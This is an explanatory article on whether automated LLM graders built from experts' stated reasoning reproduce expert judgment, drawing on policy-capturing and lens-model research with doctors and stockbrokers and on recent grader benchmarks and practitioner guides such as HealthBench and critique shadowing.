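# Do automated graders built from experts' stated reasoning reproduce expert judgment?

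## How an expert's judgment is modelled

An automated grader is software that scores or compares work in place of a human expert. Many graders now use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. To build an LLM grader, developers commonly ask experts how they judge, turn the answers into a rubric or prompt, and have the model apply it to cases the experts never read. This method assumes that experts can describe their judgment well enough for someone else to copy it. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1950s, often on clinicians, and their tools can be applied to graders with little change.

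The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, usually added written comments, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. A model received the same instructions as the researchers and had to predict one particular researcher's verdict. In some runs it also received the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals, which helped some models but not others. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would have agreed with the verdict an estimated 77% of the time. These were comparatively clear cases, because the benchmark included only pairs where the researcher felt strongly confident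 and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

Part of the shortfall was traced to the models considering how well an idea answered the question that had prompted it. Both the researchers and the models had been instructed to judge only the idea's content. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' justifications suggested that fit to the question had driven 42% of their predictions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 of them.

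An expert's stated reasoning, the expert's actual judgments, and the grader's judgments can all differ. To compare them, researchers break a judgment into cues and weights. A cue is a feature of a case that can affect the judgment, such as the novelty of a proposal or the clarity of its plan. A cue's weight is how much the overall judgment changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. An expert's stated policy is the set of cues and weights the expert claims to use, while a rationale is the expert's explanation of one verdict. The captured policy is the set of cues and weights a researcher estimates from the expert's actual judgments. Self-insight is how closely an expert's stated and captured policies match.

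Experts can also disagree during cue reading, the step before weighing, in which they decide how a case stands on a single cue, such as whether a plan is feasible. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, and 21% to researchers valuing or combining importance, tractability and novelty differently. A more accurate list of weights could help with the second group but not with the misreadings.

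*TASTE* compares verdicts only with other verdicts and has no record of how the proposed projects would have turned out, so these percentages don't show whether any verdict was right. In other fields there is an outcome to predict, such as a patient's later diagnosis or a student's later grades. A grader can agree closely with an expert and still predict the outcome badly, or the reverse.

### Estimating weights from judgments

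Researchers use policy capturing, also known as judgment analysis, to find out what an expert does. Joe Ward recalled that both names came from informal discussions at the personnel laboratory of Lackland Air Force Base (Brunswik Society, 2022). The Oregon psychologist Paul Hoffman gave an early and full account of the procedure in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), where he used it on people who judged strangers' intelligence or sociability from sheets of scores.

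The researcher first chooses the cues, then records a value for each cue in every case, as a number or an ordered category. Hoffman admitted that this is a restriction, because clinicians normally also have interviews and impressions. He defended it by arguing that nobody can work out how an expert combined information without knowing what the information was. The restriction is more serious for written work, because someone must first turn a quality such as novelty into a number.

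Next the expert judges many cases. In Hoffman's examples, two participants rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, and two others rated the sociability of 150 people from eight scores on a personality test. All four judged the same profiles again several days later. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens-model studies in which participants made an average of 88 judgments each.

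The researcher then fits a linear regression, which describes each judgment J as a weighted sum of the cues X plus an error:

J = b_0 + b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2 + … + b_k X_k + e

Least squares finds the coefficients b that bring the predictions as close as possible to the judgments. The multiple correlation R, which is the correlation between predictions and judgments, measures how well a weighted sum describes this expert's judgments. An R near 1 means that they match a weighted sum almost exactly.

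Reading weights off the coefficients takes more care than it may seem. Suppose that one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, a second cue does not correlate with them at all, and the cues correlate .707 with each other. The regression then gives standardised coefficients (coefficients for cues measured on a common scale) of .80 and −.57. The second cue would get its −.57 even if the expert had never been shown it. Hoffman therefore proposed relative weights,

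w_i = β_i × r_i / R²

where β_i is the standardised coefficient of cue i and r_i is that cue's correlation with the judgments. Relative weights add up to 1, and in the example they come to 1.00 and 0, which fits an expert who ignored the second cue.

Hoffman's formula did not settle how to measure a cue's importance. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, listed five kinds of statistical index for it. The indices agree when the cues are uncorrelated but may contradict one another otherwise, and John and Edwards considered it an open empirical question which one is psychologically valid. Strong correlations between cues also make the coefficients unstable from sample to sample. An experimenter can avoid these correlations by constructing artificial cases that cover every combination of cue levels, but six cues at three levels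 each require 729 cases, and some combinations may never occur in practice. A difference between a captured policy and what an expert says can therefore come partly from the regression.

The last step is to test the regression on cases that were not used to fit it, because a regression always fits its own data somewhat better than new data. For the two participants who judged intelligence, Hoffman reported multiple correlations of .948 and .829 after a statistical correction for this. The correlations were about the same on a separate sample of profiles, at .937 and .837.

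No grader can perfectly match an expert who gives different verdicts on the same case. The repeated judgments can therefore also be used to estimate each expert's agreement ceiling, the highest agreement any grader could reach given the expert's inconsistency. If the differences between sessions are random, the ceiling for a correlation with one session's judgments is the square root of the correlation between sessions. Hoffman's first participant had a correlation between sessions of .876 and so a ceiling of about .94, which a weighted sum of nine numbers reached. The second participant had a correlation of .836 and so a ceiling of about .91, but the weighted sum fell short of it. After allowing for unreliability, Hoffman found that the sum left 17.7% of the variance in this participant's judgments unexplained, so the judgments followed some regular pattern that the sum did not describe.

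### Asking experts for their weights

Stated weights come from simpler procedures. Hoffman asked participants to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and reported that they were generally satisfied with the task and confident in it, no matter how complicated they believed their own method to be. Other researchers ask experts to rate each cue, for example from 1 to 10, to rank the cues, or to choose the more important cue in every pair. In a ratio method, the expert gives the least important cue 10 points and scores the others in proportion.

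The procedure used to obtain the weights can affect them. John and Edwards suspected that dividing points draws attention to the differences between weights, when the ratios are what matters, though nobody had tested this. A ranking gives only the order of the weights, so the researcher must supply their sizes. For four cues, one common formula turns the ranks into weights of .40, .30, .20 and .10, and another gives .48, .24, .16 and .12. John and Edwards found little reason in theory or evidence to prefer either.

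Experts can also explain their judgments in ordinary language, in an interview, in comments beside a score, or by thinking aloud as they work through a case. This lets them describe rules that no division of points can express, such as that one cue matters only when another is high. Someone then has to translate the explanation into a rule that yields a verdict, and in an LLM grader the language model does this.

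Hoffman described an early attempt at such a translation. For a 1957 doctoral dissertation, H. T. Martin interviewed five counselling psychologists at length about how they judged sociability from the eight test scores. One of them, "Psychologist D", explained in detail how he looked for an overall pattern. He gave a high rating only if at least two of the scores for exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality were well above average and abasement was average or low. He considered the remaining four scores in pairs, and counted a pair only if both scores were extreme.

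The model built from this account had six variables. Two were products of paired scores, and a transformation made scores near the average count for little, as D had said they should. Regression supplied the weights. The model's predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores, which ignored what D had said about patterns, correlated .91. D had also stated his own weights for the six variables, and he gave both products more importance than the regression did. Hoffman remarked that a person perhaps "likes to think of himself as being more complex than he actually is".

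This result comes from one psychologist, and Hoffman warned against building on a sample of one for which he had no margins of error. Someone other than D translated D's words into the products and the transformation, and another translation might have worked better. Still, D's account was careful and specific, the kind a developer would gladly put into a prompt, and the added complexity did not improve predictions of his ratings.

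### The lens model

Policy capturing describes the expert alone. To ask whether the expert is right, a researcher must also describe the task. The usual framework for describing both is the lens model of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, considered Brunswik's great insight to be that psychology needs models of the tasks people face as much as models of the people. Brunswik took the idea of the lens from his colleague Fritz Heider, and Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, call it somewhat misleading to credit Brunswik alone.

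A diagram of the lens model has the outcome on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines run from the outcome to each cue and from each cue to the judgment, like rays through a lens. The lines on the left show how well each cue indicates the outcome, and those on the right show how strongly the expert's judgment depends on each cue. An arc over the figure joins the judgment to the outcome and represents achievement, the correlation between them.

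Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to clinical judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, consider that work the precursor of much policy capturing. In Hammond's 1955 example, as described by Kaufmann and colleagues, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median achievement of .47.

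In 1964 Hammond and others published an equation that takes achievement apart. It needs two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and one predicting the expert's judgment:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the multiple correlation of the outcome with the cues. It measures how predictable the task is from those cues by a weighted sum.
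- R_s is the multiple correlation of the expert's judgments with the cues, or how closely the expert follows a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It measures how well the expert's weights suit the task.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is above zero when the expert picks up something valid that the weighted sums leave out, such as an unlisted cue or a curved relationship.

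The equation holds because the errors of a least-squares regression do not correlate with any of the cues used in it. Regressing the outcome and the judgment on the cues splits each into a predicted part and an error. The predicted parts are weighted sums of the cues, so neither correlates with either error. The correlation between outcome and judgment therefore comes only from the correlation between the predicted parts, which gives the first term of the equation, and the correlation between the errors, which gives the second.

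Suppose an admissions officer predicts applicants' college grades from school marks and test scores, with R_e = .80, R_s = .75, G = .90 and C = .20. The first term is .90 × .80 × .75 = .54. The second is .20 × .60 × .66, or about .08. The two terms add up to an achievement of about .62, of which .54 comes from the part of the officer's judgment that a weighted sum can describe.

That would be a good result compared with published results. Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 tasks from 78 papers and found a mean achievement of .55. The means for the other terms were .81 for G, .80 for R_s, .79 for R_e and only .05 for C. A smaller analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, reported a mean achievement of .42 over 43 tasks, and as low as .22 for studies in psychology.

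Researchers often call R_s "consistency", which can mislead because R_s is low both for an expert whose judgments vary from day to day and for one who steadily follows a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. Researchers can distinguish the two only with repeated judgments like Hoffman's.

### How far stated weights can reproduce an expert

The same property of least squares yields a result about graders. Let S be the score that a case receives when someone applies the expert's stated weights to the cues as a weighted sum. Let J be the expert's judgment and M the prediction of the captured policy, so that J = M + e. The error e does not correlate with any cue, and S consists of nothing but cues, so S and e do not correlate either. The covariance of S with J therefore equals its covariance with M. Dividing by the standard deviations turns covariances into correlations, and the standard deviation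 of M is R_s times that of J. The result is

correlation of S with J = (correlation of S with M) × R_s

A stated-weight model's agreement with the expert equals its agreement with the captured policy multiplied by R_s. This holds exactly on the cases used to fit the regression and approximately on new cases of the same kind.

Suppose an expert judges answers by clarity and novelty, two uncorrelated cues. The captured policy has standardised coefficients of .70 for clarity and .27 for novelty, so R_s is .75. The expert says that the two cues count equally. A grader with equal weights correlates .91 with the captured policy and .91 × .75, or about .69, with the expert's judgments. Correct weights would raise the second correlation only to .75, because the expert's judgments don't exactly follow any weighted sum of the cues. This accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation,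 though a reader who saw only the .69 might conclude that the expert had described the policy badly.

R_s is thus the limit for any grader that adds up these cues, however its weights are chosen. The agreement ceiling may be higher. An LLM grader that reads the full text can respond to features that nobody listed as cues, or apply rules that are not sums, so it may reproduce some of what the regression treats as error.

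The identity also holds with the expert's judgments and the outcomes swapped, so the captured policy correlates with the outcome at G × R_e. For the admissions officer, this correlation is .72, compared with the officer's own achievement of .62. Replacing an expert with a regression model of that expert's judgments is called judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called bootstrapping.

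### Prediction and process

Even a regression that predicts an expert's judgments almost perfectly does not show how the expert thinks. Hoffman illustrated this with two formulas that give the same result whenever X and Y are positive, X + Y and the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. Judgments that fit one formula fit the other equally well, so no number of them can show which calculation, if either, the expert used.

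Hoffman called a regression a "paramorphic" representation of judgment, meaning that it is correct at its own level of description but does not describe the structure underneath. He borrowed the term from mineralogists, who call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph. Both minerals are calcium carbonate, but their crystals differ.

A mismatch between stated and captured weights shows that the stated weights, used in a sum, predict the expert's judgments less well than other weights would. It does not prove that the expert misdescribed their thinking, because they may have been describing a process other than a sum. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if the process is not additive, the importance of a single cue may be difficult or impossible to determine. This matters less to someone building a grader than to a psychologist, because a grader only has to predict the verdicts, and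 D's verdicts were easier to predict from the plain sum, however D reached them.

Policy capturing also works on automated graders. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens model to organisations and language models to see whether they weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. Researchers can also examine a language model's internal states, which they cannot do with a human expert. *Represented but misread* (2026) therefore divides the judgment side of the lens into two stages. The model first encodes the cues of a text internally and then uses that representation to produce an answer, so it can encode a cue but ignore it or use it wrongly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar distinction using behaviour alone. Its 500 scenarios test whether a model can identify a cue when asked directly and, separately, how much the cue affects its verdict. Models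 that could identify a cue did not always give it matching influence. A grader may therefore identify every cue it is tested on and still weigh the cues differently from the expert it stands in for.

Researchers hold four main views of graders built from experts' stated reasoning. Some think experts misreport the weights behind their judgments, so a grader that follows the report repeats the mistake. Others think written reasons suffice once someone has divided them into separate rubric items. *PRBench* (2025), in which two language models agreed with experts on whether an answer met such items about as closely as two experts agreed with each other, supports this view. Those who favour judgmental bootstrapping expect a model to improve on the expert, because it applies the expert's policy consistently and without the lapses. Still others think a language model adds its own priorities to whatever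 the expert wrote, as the models in *TASTE* did when they continued to reward proposals for answering the question.

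## The view that experts misdescribe how they judge

Suppose an expert tells a developer that ten features of an answer affect its grade, but the expert's verdicts depend on only four of them. A grader built from this description will also apply the other six to every answer. More detail from the same expert may only add to the error, and interviews with other experts won't reveal it if they share the mistaken belief about how they judge. Researchers who take this view would rather collect many of the expert's verdicts and estimate from them how much each feature counts.

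Ten and four are close to the averages that psychologists found for family doctors in the 1990s. An earlier study of stockbrokers gave a more mixed result.

### Two stockbrokers

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two young stockbrokers to rate how strongly they would recommend buying shares in each of 128 imaginary companies. Broker A helped design the task by picking 11 factors from standard company reports as the minimum he would need to make a recommendation comfortably, and he could explain at length why each one belonged. They included the company's near-term prospects, its ratio of share price to earnings and the trends in its share price. Each factor had two levels, such as good or poor, and Slovic chose the 128 companies from the 2,048 possible combinations so that he could separate the effects of the factors.

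Each broker's ratings depended mostly on three factors. For Broker A, these were near-term prospects, the price-earnings ratio and the trend in quarterly earnings, which together accounted for 68% of the variance in his ratings. Broker B's top three accounted for just over 60%, but only the price-earnings ratio was among the top three for both. A had recruited B as someone with a similar approach to choosing stocks, yet their ratings had a correlation of only .32.

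After finishing the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how much he felt each had influenced him. Slovic compared these points with two measures of influence. One was the change in the average rating when a factor went from its lower level to its higher one. Broker A's points were extremely close to this measure, and Broker B's were less accurate. The other was the share of variance that each factor explained, and neither broker's points were close to it. Variance depends on the square of the change, so it makes large influences look larger relative to small ones. Near-term prospects moved A's average rating by 2.17 points and the trend in profit margins moved it by .36, a ratio of 6 to 1 that becomes about 36 to 1 in variance.

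Slovic preferred the first measure partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. That argument is circular if the aim is to find out whether they do. But the first measure is also closer to what a weight means in a rubric, and by that measure Broker A described his own weighting well.

Slovic also found it noteworthy that several of the factors A had carefully selected had no significant effect on his ratings. Five of the 11 had none by themselves, but four of those five had an effect in combination with another factor. For example, a high dividend raised A's rating of a company when its profit margin was falling and lowered the rating when the margin was rising. For both brokers, the number of shares outstanding was the only factor with no detectable effect of either kind.

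Two brokers are too few to support a general claim. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), reported a further experiment on investment judgments, but they told readers to treat it as an illustration of the method because its sample and cases were limited. It is therefore weak evidence on questions such as whether self-insight declines with experience. A decline is plausible because practice can make a process automatic, which gives people less access to its steps, as Harries (1995) points out in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis in psychology.

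### Many stated cues, few used

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971). According to Harries's summary, they concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate that of a few major ones. A graph of captured weights typically has one or two peaks and a long stretch near zero, while a graph of stated weights is much flatter.

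Some of the studies that Harries collected show large differences between how people said they used cues and how they actually used them. In a 1970 study, 131 students judged nations from four cues. Although 98% reported using all four, only 26% did. In a 1986 study, 89 doctors assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis from ten cues. Regression weights explained 73% of the variance in their judgments on average, while the doctors' stated weights explained 39%. Equal weights explained 41% and did better than the stated weights for 49 of the 89 doctors. The arthritis result is an extreme case, since most other studies that made this comparison found that stated weights did better than equal ones.

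Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) provide the most detailed comparison, cue by cue, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*. They recruited 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England, and showed each one 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol on a computer. For each patient, the doctor marked, from 0 to 100%, how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers randomly generated each patient's values for 13 cues so that no two cues correlated above .20. They then used regression to estimate each doctor's captured policy, meaning how each cue affected that doctor's ratings. In an interview straight after the task, the doctors said which way each cue had influenced them and rated its influence from 0 to 10.

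The table gives the results for eight of the cues. A negative weight means the cue made doctors less likely to prescribe. The last column gives the number of doctors for whom the cue had a statistically significant effect in the regression, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Cue | Median stated weight (−10 to 10) | Mean captured weight (−1 to 1) | Doctors who said they used it (of 34) | Doctors with a significant effect (of 33) |
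|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 9 | .38 | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 7 | .15 | 31 | 22 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 6 | .17 | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | .06 | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 6 | .09 | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 6 | .06 | 32 | 8 |
| Age | −6.5 | −.07 | 26 | 10 |
| Smoking | −3.5 | −.09 | 30 | 14 |

The average doctor claimed to have used about ten of the 13 cues, but the regressions detected about four. Doctors rated family history almost as highly as cholesterol, though cholesterol had about six times the weight in the regressions. Some were also wrong about the direction of an effect. Eleven said that smoking made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a significant effect in that direction for only three.

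Doctors who said they had ignored a cue usually had, but their claims to have used a cue were unreliable. A developer can therefore trust what an expert leaves out of a list of cues more than what the expert includes.

Harries repeated the comparison with decisions about preventing migraine and about hormone replacement therapy. The average correlation between a doctor's stated and captured weights was between .66 and .69 on all three tasks, which suggests a fair degree of insight. But when the stated weights were used as a formula, they explained much less of the variance in the doctors' decisions than the regressions did: 21% against 42% for cholesterol, 36% against 64% for migraine and 27% against 47% for hormone therapy.

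Evans and colleagues mainly faulted the doctors' decisions rather than their stated reasoning. They thought the doctors knew that family history and blood pressure affect the risk of heart disease but couldn't weigh so many factors in their heads. If so, a grader built from the doctors' stated reasoning would reproduce their decisions badly but might still lead to better treatment. The argument for training graders on decisions is strongest when the goal is to match the expert.

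### Beliefs about what ought to matter

The best-known explanation for such errors is Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) argument, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they made a judgment, people instead consult their general beliefs about what would plausibly cause it. In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. They said they chose it for its quality and didn't mention its position.

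Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, remarked that this work, with its six experiments, had reopened an old debate, which remains open. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but added that no research programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection should be able to reach.

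The prescribing studies offer separate support, from experts at a familiar task. If doctors describe a shared idea of good practice, their descriptions should be more alike than their decisions, and Harries found that they were. The doctors should also misdescribe their decisions in similar ways. On the cholesterol task, the gap between the weights they stated and the weights captured from their decisions differed significantly between cues but not between doctors. As a group, they overstated the weight they gave the standard risk factors, as they might if they had learned from the same textbooks.

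A grader built from such descriptions would have too many rubric items. Experts would endorse each item when asked, but several items would have almost no connection with their verdicts. Graders built from different experts' descriptions would also agree with one another more than the experts do, so a developer could mistake their agreement for evidence of accuracy. Policy capturing with the rubric items as cues would identify the superfluous ones, because their weights would be near zero.

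### Looking at a cue and using it

Experts may instead correctly remember which cues they looked at and assume that those cues affected their verdict. A doctor who checks every patient's blood pressure will remember doing so, even if the reading rarely changes the prescription.

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, tested this idea with 30 family doctors. In the version that Harries describes in her thesis, the computer hid the values of all 13 cues until the doctor chose to reveal them. Across 100 patients, the typical doctor revealed six to seven cues per patient, but only about four had a significant effect on the decisions. For the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed stable since an earlier session, the weights they stated correlated .65 with how often they had looked at each cue and .46 with the weights captured from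 their decisions.

This fits the idea that the doctors were reporting their attention, but a shared theory of good practice could also explain it. Doctors presumably look at the cues they believe are relevant, so such a theory could shape both where they looked and the ratings they gave. Harries found support for both explanations and could not separate them.

If experts confuse the criteria they attended to with the criteria that determined their verdicts, a grader built from their account would weight the criteria too evenly. An expert who considers the methods, novelty and presentation of every proposal will remember attending to all three and may assign them similar numbers of points, even when novelty decides nearly every verdict. Shortening the rubric would not fix this, because the remaining weights would still be too close together. Policy capturing, which estimates weights from the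 expert's actual verdicts, would show a wider spread than the expert had stated.

### Knowledge without words

Experts may also leave things out. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can recognise a familiar face among many others but usually can't explain how. Slovic retold a story about a radiologist, famous for his diagnoses, who was asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a secondary tumour and replied, "Because it looks like it!"

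Harries thought family doctors learn much of their decision-making in this way. Medical schools teach which facts are relevant to a diagnosis, but nobody teaches a trainee how much weight to give each fact in every kind of case. She compared this to an experienced driver describing a journey, who mentions turnings and traffic lights but leaves out the continual small judgments that kept the car on the road.

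She also cites a 1989 experiment that resembles building a grader. Participants learned a task with hidden rules through practice, then wrote instructions for people who had not practised it. Those who followed the instructions did better than chance and improved as the instructions improved, but they never did as well as the people who wrote them, because the instructions left out some of what the writers knew.

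The prescribing studies can't show whether experts omit cues, because the imaginary patients had no features beyond the 13 on the list. They do offer evidence on whether doctors know their own weights but can't put them into numbers. Harries, Evans and Dennis asked 32 doctors to pick out their own policies from sets that included their colleagues'. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those inferred from their decisions. Harries concluded that difficulty expressing their knowledge did not explain the doctors' errors.

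If experts rely on cues they never mention, a grader built from their rationales will lack those cues, and adjusting its weights won't add them. Repeated judgments can show that a rubric misses something consistent in the verdicts, as Hoffman's weighted sum did for his second participant, but not whether the missing part is a cue or a rule for combining cues. A model trained on the verdicts and the full text of the cases might pick up the missing cue, but it might also pick up a feature that happened to go with high grades in the training set.

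### How much of the gap comes from the measurements

The main objection to this evidence is that it treats captured weights, which are estimates, as the expert's true weights. The figure of four cues per doctor counts only cues whose effects reached statistical significance. With 130 patients and a typical fit, a cue needed a captured weight of about .14 to reach significance. A cue with a true weight of .10 would have missed that threshold about seven times in ten, and the researchers would have counted it as unused even though the doctor used it.

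The doctors' inconsistency made small effects harder to find. When 30 of them judged 100 of the patients again in the later session, their new decisions correlated only .48 on average with the old ones. Harries also tested the regressions on the same decisions she had fitted them to, which overstated how well they fit. With 13 cues and 130 patients, a regression would explain about 10% of the variance even in random decisions. The usual correction for this lowers the variance the regressions explain on the cholesterol task from 42% to about 36%, which is still well above the 21% explained by the stated weights.

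Stated and captured weights may also refer to different sets of patients. Cholesterol levels in the experiment ranged only from 6.5 to 8.0 millimoles per litre, and a cue that varies less tends to influence decisions less. A doctor who rates cholesterol's importance while thinking of the patients seen in an ordinary week could give an honest answer that doesn't match the regression.

Another possibility is that doctors use the rating scale badly, for instance by avoiding its lower end. Harries checked this by comparing only the rank order of the weights, and the average correlation was still just .59 for the cholesterol decisions. Rescaling the ratings also can't explain why diabetes had a significant effect on 22 doctors and family history on seven, because both cues have the same median rating of 7 in the table.

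Weighted sums can also hide the use of a cue, as they would have for Broker A's dividends. A doctor might consider a patient's attitude only after deciding that the drug is medically justified, and still be right to call it very important. Harries fitted alternatives to the plain sum and concluded that conditional rules like this didn't account for the overrating. Her result makes this explanation less likely for the doctors she studied, but it is weak evidence about experts who grade essays or research proposals, where one serious flaw can make every other quality irrelevant.

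Some of the error may arise only when a researcher turns an expert's description into numbers. Harries cites the psychologists Berndt and Annica Brehmer, who raised this possibility and pointed to a 1983 study in which participants explained their policies to one another well enough for the listeners to reproduce their judgments. Harries doubted that translation was the whole problem, since some people show good self-insight even when researchers question them in the usual way. But an LLM grader is much closer to those listeners than to a regression formula, because it can use a description without first converting it into points.

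## The view that experts' written reasons are a sound basis for a grader

People who build LLM graders show an expert a finished piece of work and ask for a verdict on whether it is good enough, with a few sentences explaining why. A language model then reads those sentences much as a new colleague would. The builders rarely ask the expert to divide 100 points among cues. On this view, the studies of doctors and stockbrokers tested a poor way of using what experts say, because the researchers asked for general weights and combined them in a sum.

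Supporters also think a written reason has uses that a regression weight lacks. An expert who disagrees with a grader's verdict can find the sentence responsible and rewrite it. The same sentence can help teach a new employee or judge a case with features that nobody had listed as cues. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that grades each rubric item separately, so that a developer can see which items are unreliable and reuse the rest. If experts misdescribe how they judge, a grader built from the description should disagree with them on new cases, and the developer can check for this before relying on it.

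### From critiques to a working grader

Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up tests for AI products, calls his version of the method "critique shadowing". He explains it in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on his site hamel.dev. The developer first finds the one person, or at most two, whose judgment the product has to satisfy, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, and then collects varied examples of the product at work. The expert marks each example as a pass or a fail and writes a critique explaining why, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until no new kinds of failure appear.

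Husain rejects 1-to-5 scales and long lists of qualities to score. In his experience, such scores tend not to correlate with experts' verdicts, and he thinks people who insist on measuring eight qualities are guessing. His view fits the finding that the family doctors claimed to use more cues than the regressions detected. Husain recommends letting the standards emerge from verdicts on particular cases.

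His main example is a feature he worked on at Honeycomb, a company that makes tools for monitoring software. The feature turned requests in plain English into database queries, and Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, decided whether each query was good. One request was for a count per hour. The generated query counted the right thing but covered only one hour. Carter explained in his critique that a request for counts "per hour" needs a period of at least ten hours, or no hourly pattern will show. A bare "fail" would have given a model no information about whether the count or the period was wrong.

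The grader's prompt contained a description of the query language, some guidelines and several examples, each with a request, a query, Carter's critique and his verdict. It instructed the model to write its own critique before giving a verdict. Husain then sent Carter a spreadsheet of queries with the grader's critiques and verdicts, Carter added his own, and Husain revised the prompt by hand. After three rounds, the grader and Carter agreed on more than 90% of the queries. About half the queries were failures, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only about half the time.

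Google's Chrome for Developers, in *Build an expert judge*, recommends a similar procedure with several experts, because a grader built on one person inherits that person's biases. The experts first write a rubric together. Each then labels 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and adds a rationale. Before any model is involved, the developer measures how well the experts agree with one another, using Cohen's kappa:

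κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If it falls below .61, the experts read each other's rationales and revise the rubric. The rubric goes into a prompt, along with a few labelled samples, only after this step. The developer runs the grader on the experts' cases, groups the disagreements, reads the model's explanations and edits the instructions until the results are good enough. The developer then gives the grader a "final exam" of 15 to 20 expert-labelled samples that it has not been run on before.

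A test of 20 samples can reveal that a grader is bad, but it is too small to establish that one is good. If a grader matches the experts on 18 of the 20, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Expert time is the main cost, and some developers limit how much of it they use. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label and explain only the cases on which several models disagree. A language model then uses both the labels and the explanations to revise the definitions that the graders follow.

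The method doesn't always work as well as it did at Honeycomb. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used a legal expert's comments as examples in prompts. The graders had to judge, as the expert had, whether passages extracted from European human rights cases adequately explained a predicted outcome. Most reached a kappa between .2 and .4, whether they received the expert's brief original comments or a polished version. These figures are unreliable because the study used only 30 documents. One difference between the two tasks is that the adequacy of a legal explanation is a matter of degree, whereas a database query either can answer a request or can't.

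### Rubrics from hundreds of experts

The best-known rubric of this kind belongs to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test chatbots' answers to medical questions. Physicians wrote the items, each of which describes something an answer should include or avoid and carries a number of points. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether an answer meets each item, one item at a time. The answer's score is the points it earns as a share of the points available.

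To check the grader, OpenAI compared it with physicians on 34 items that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 verdicts from 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians on 29,511 combinations of an answer and an item. The measure was macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of cases that both the grader and the physician marked as met, and FP and FN are the numbers that only the grader or only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for "not met". It penalises a grader that leans on the commoner verdict. The physicians' verdicts were "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of them, but its macro F1 would be only .44.

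GPT-4.1 scored .709, and a rerun on 3,000 of the cases in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gave .707. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the model and physicians and between one physician and another. The check left out the items that physicians wrote for a single conversation, which made up 85% of the 41,180 items that *Does the Citation Matter?* took from HealthBench to grade Google's AI summaries.

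*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, covers a wider range of professional work. It has 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, collected from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour, so OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to do the comparisons.

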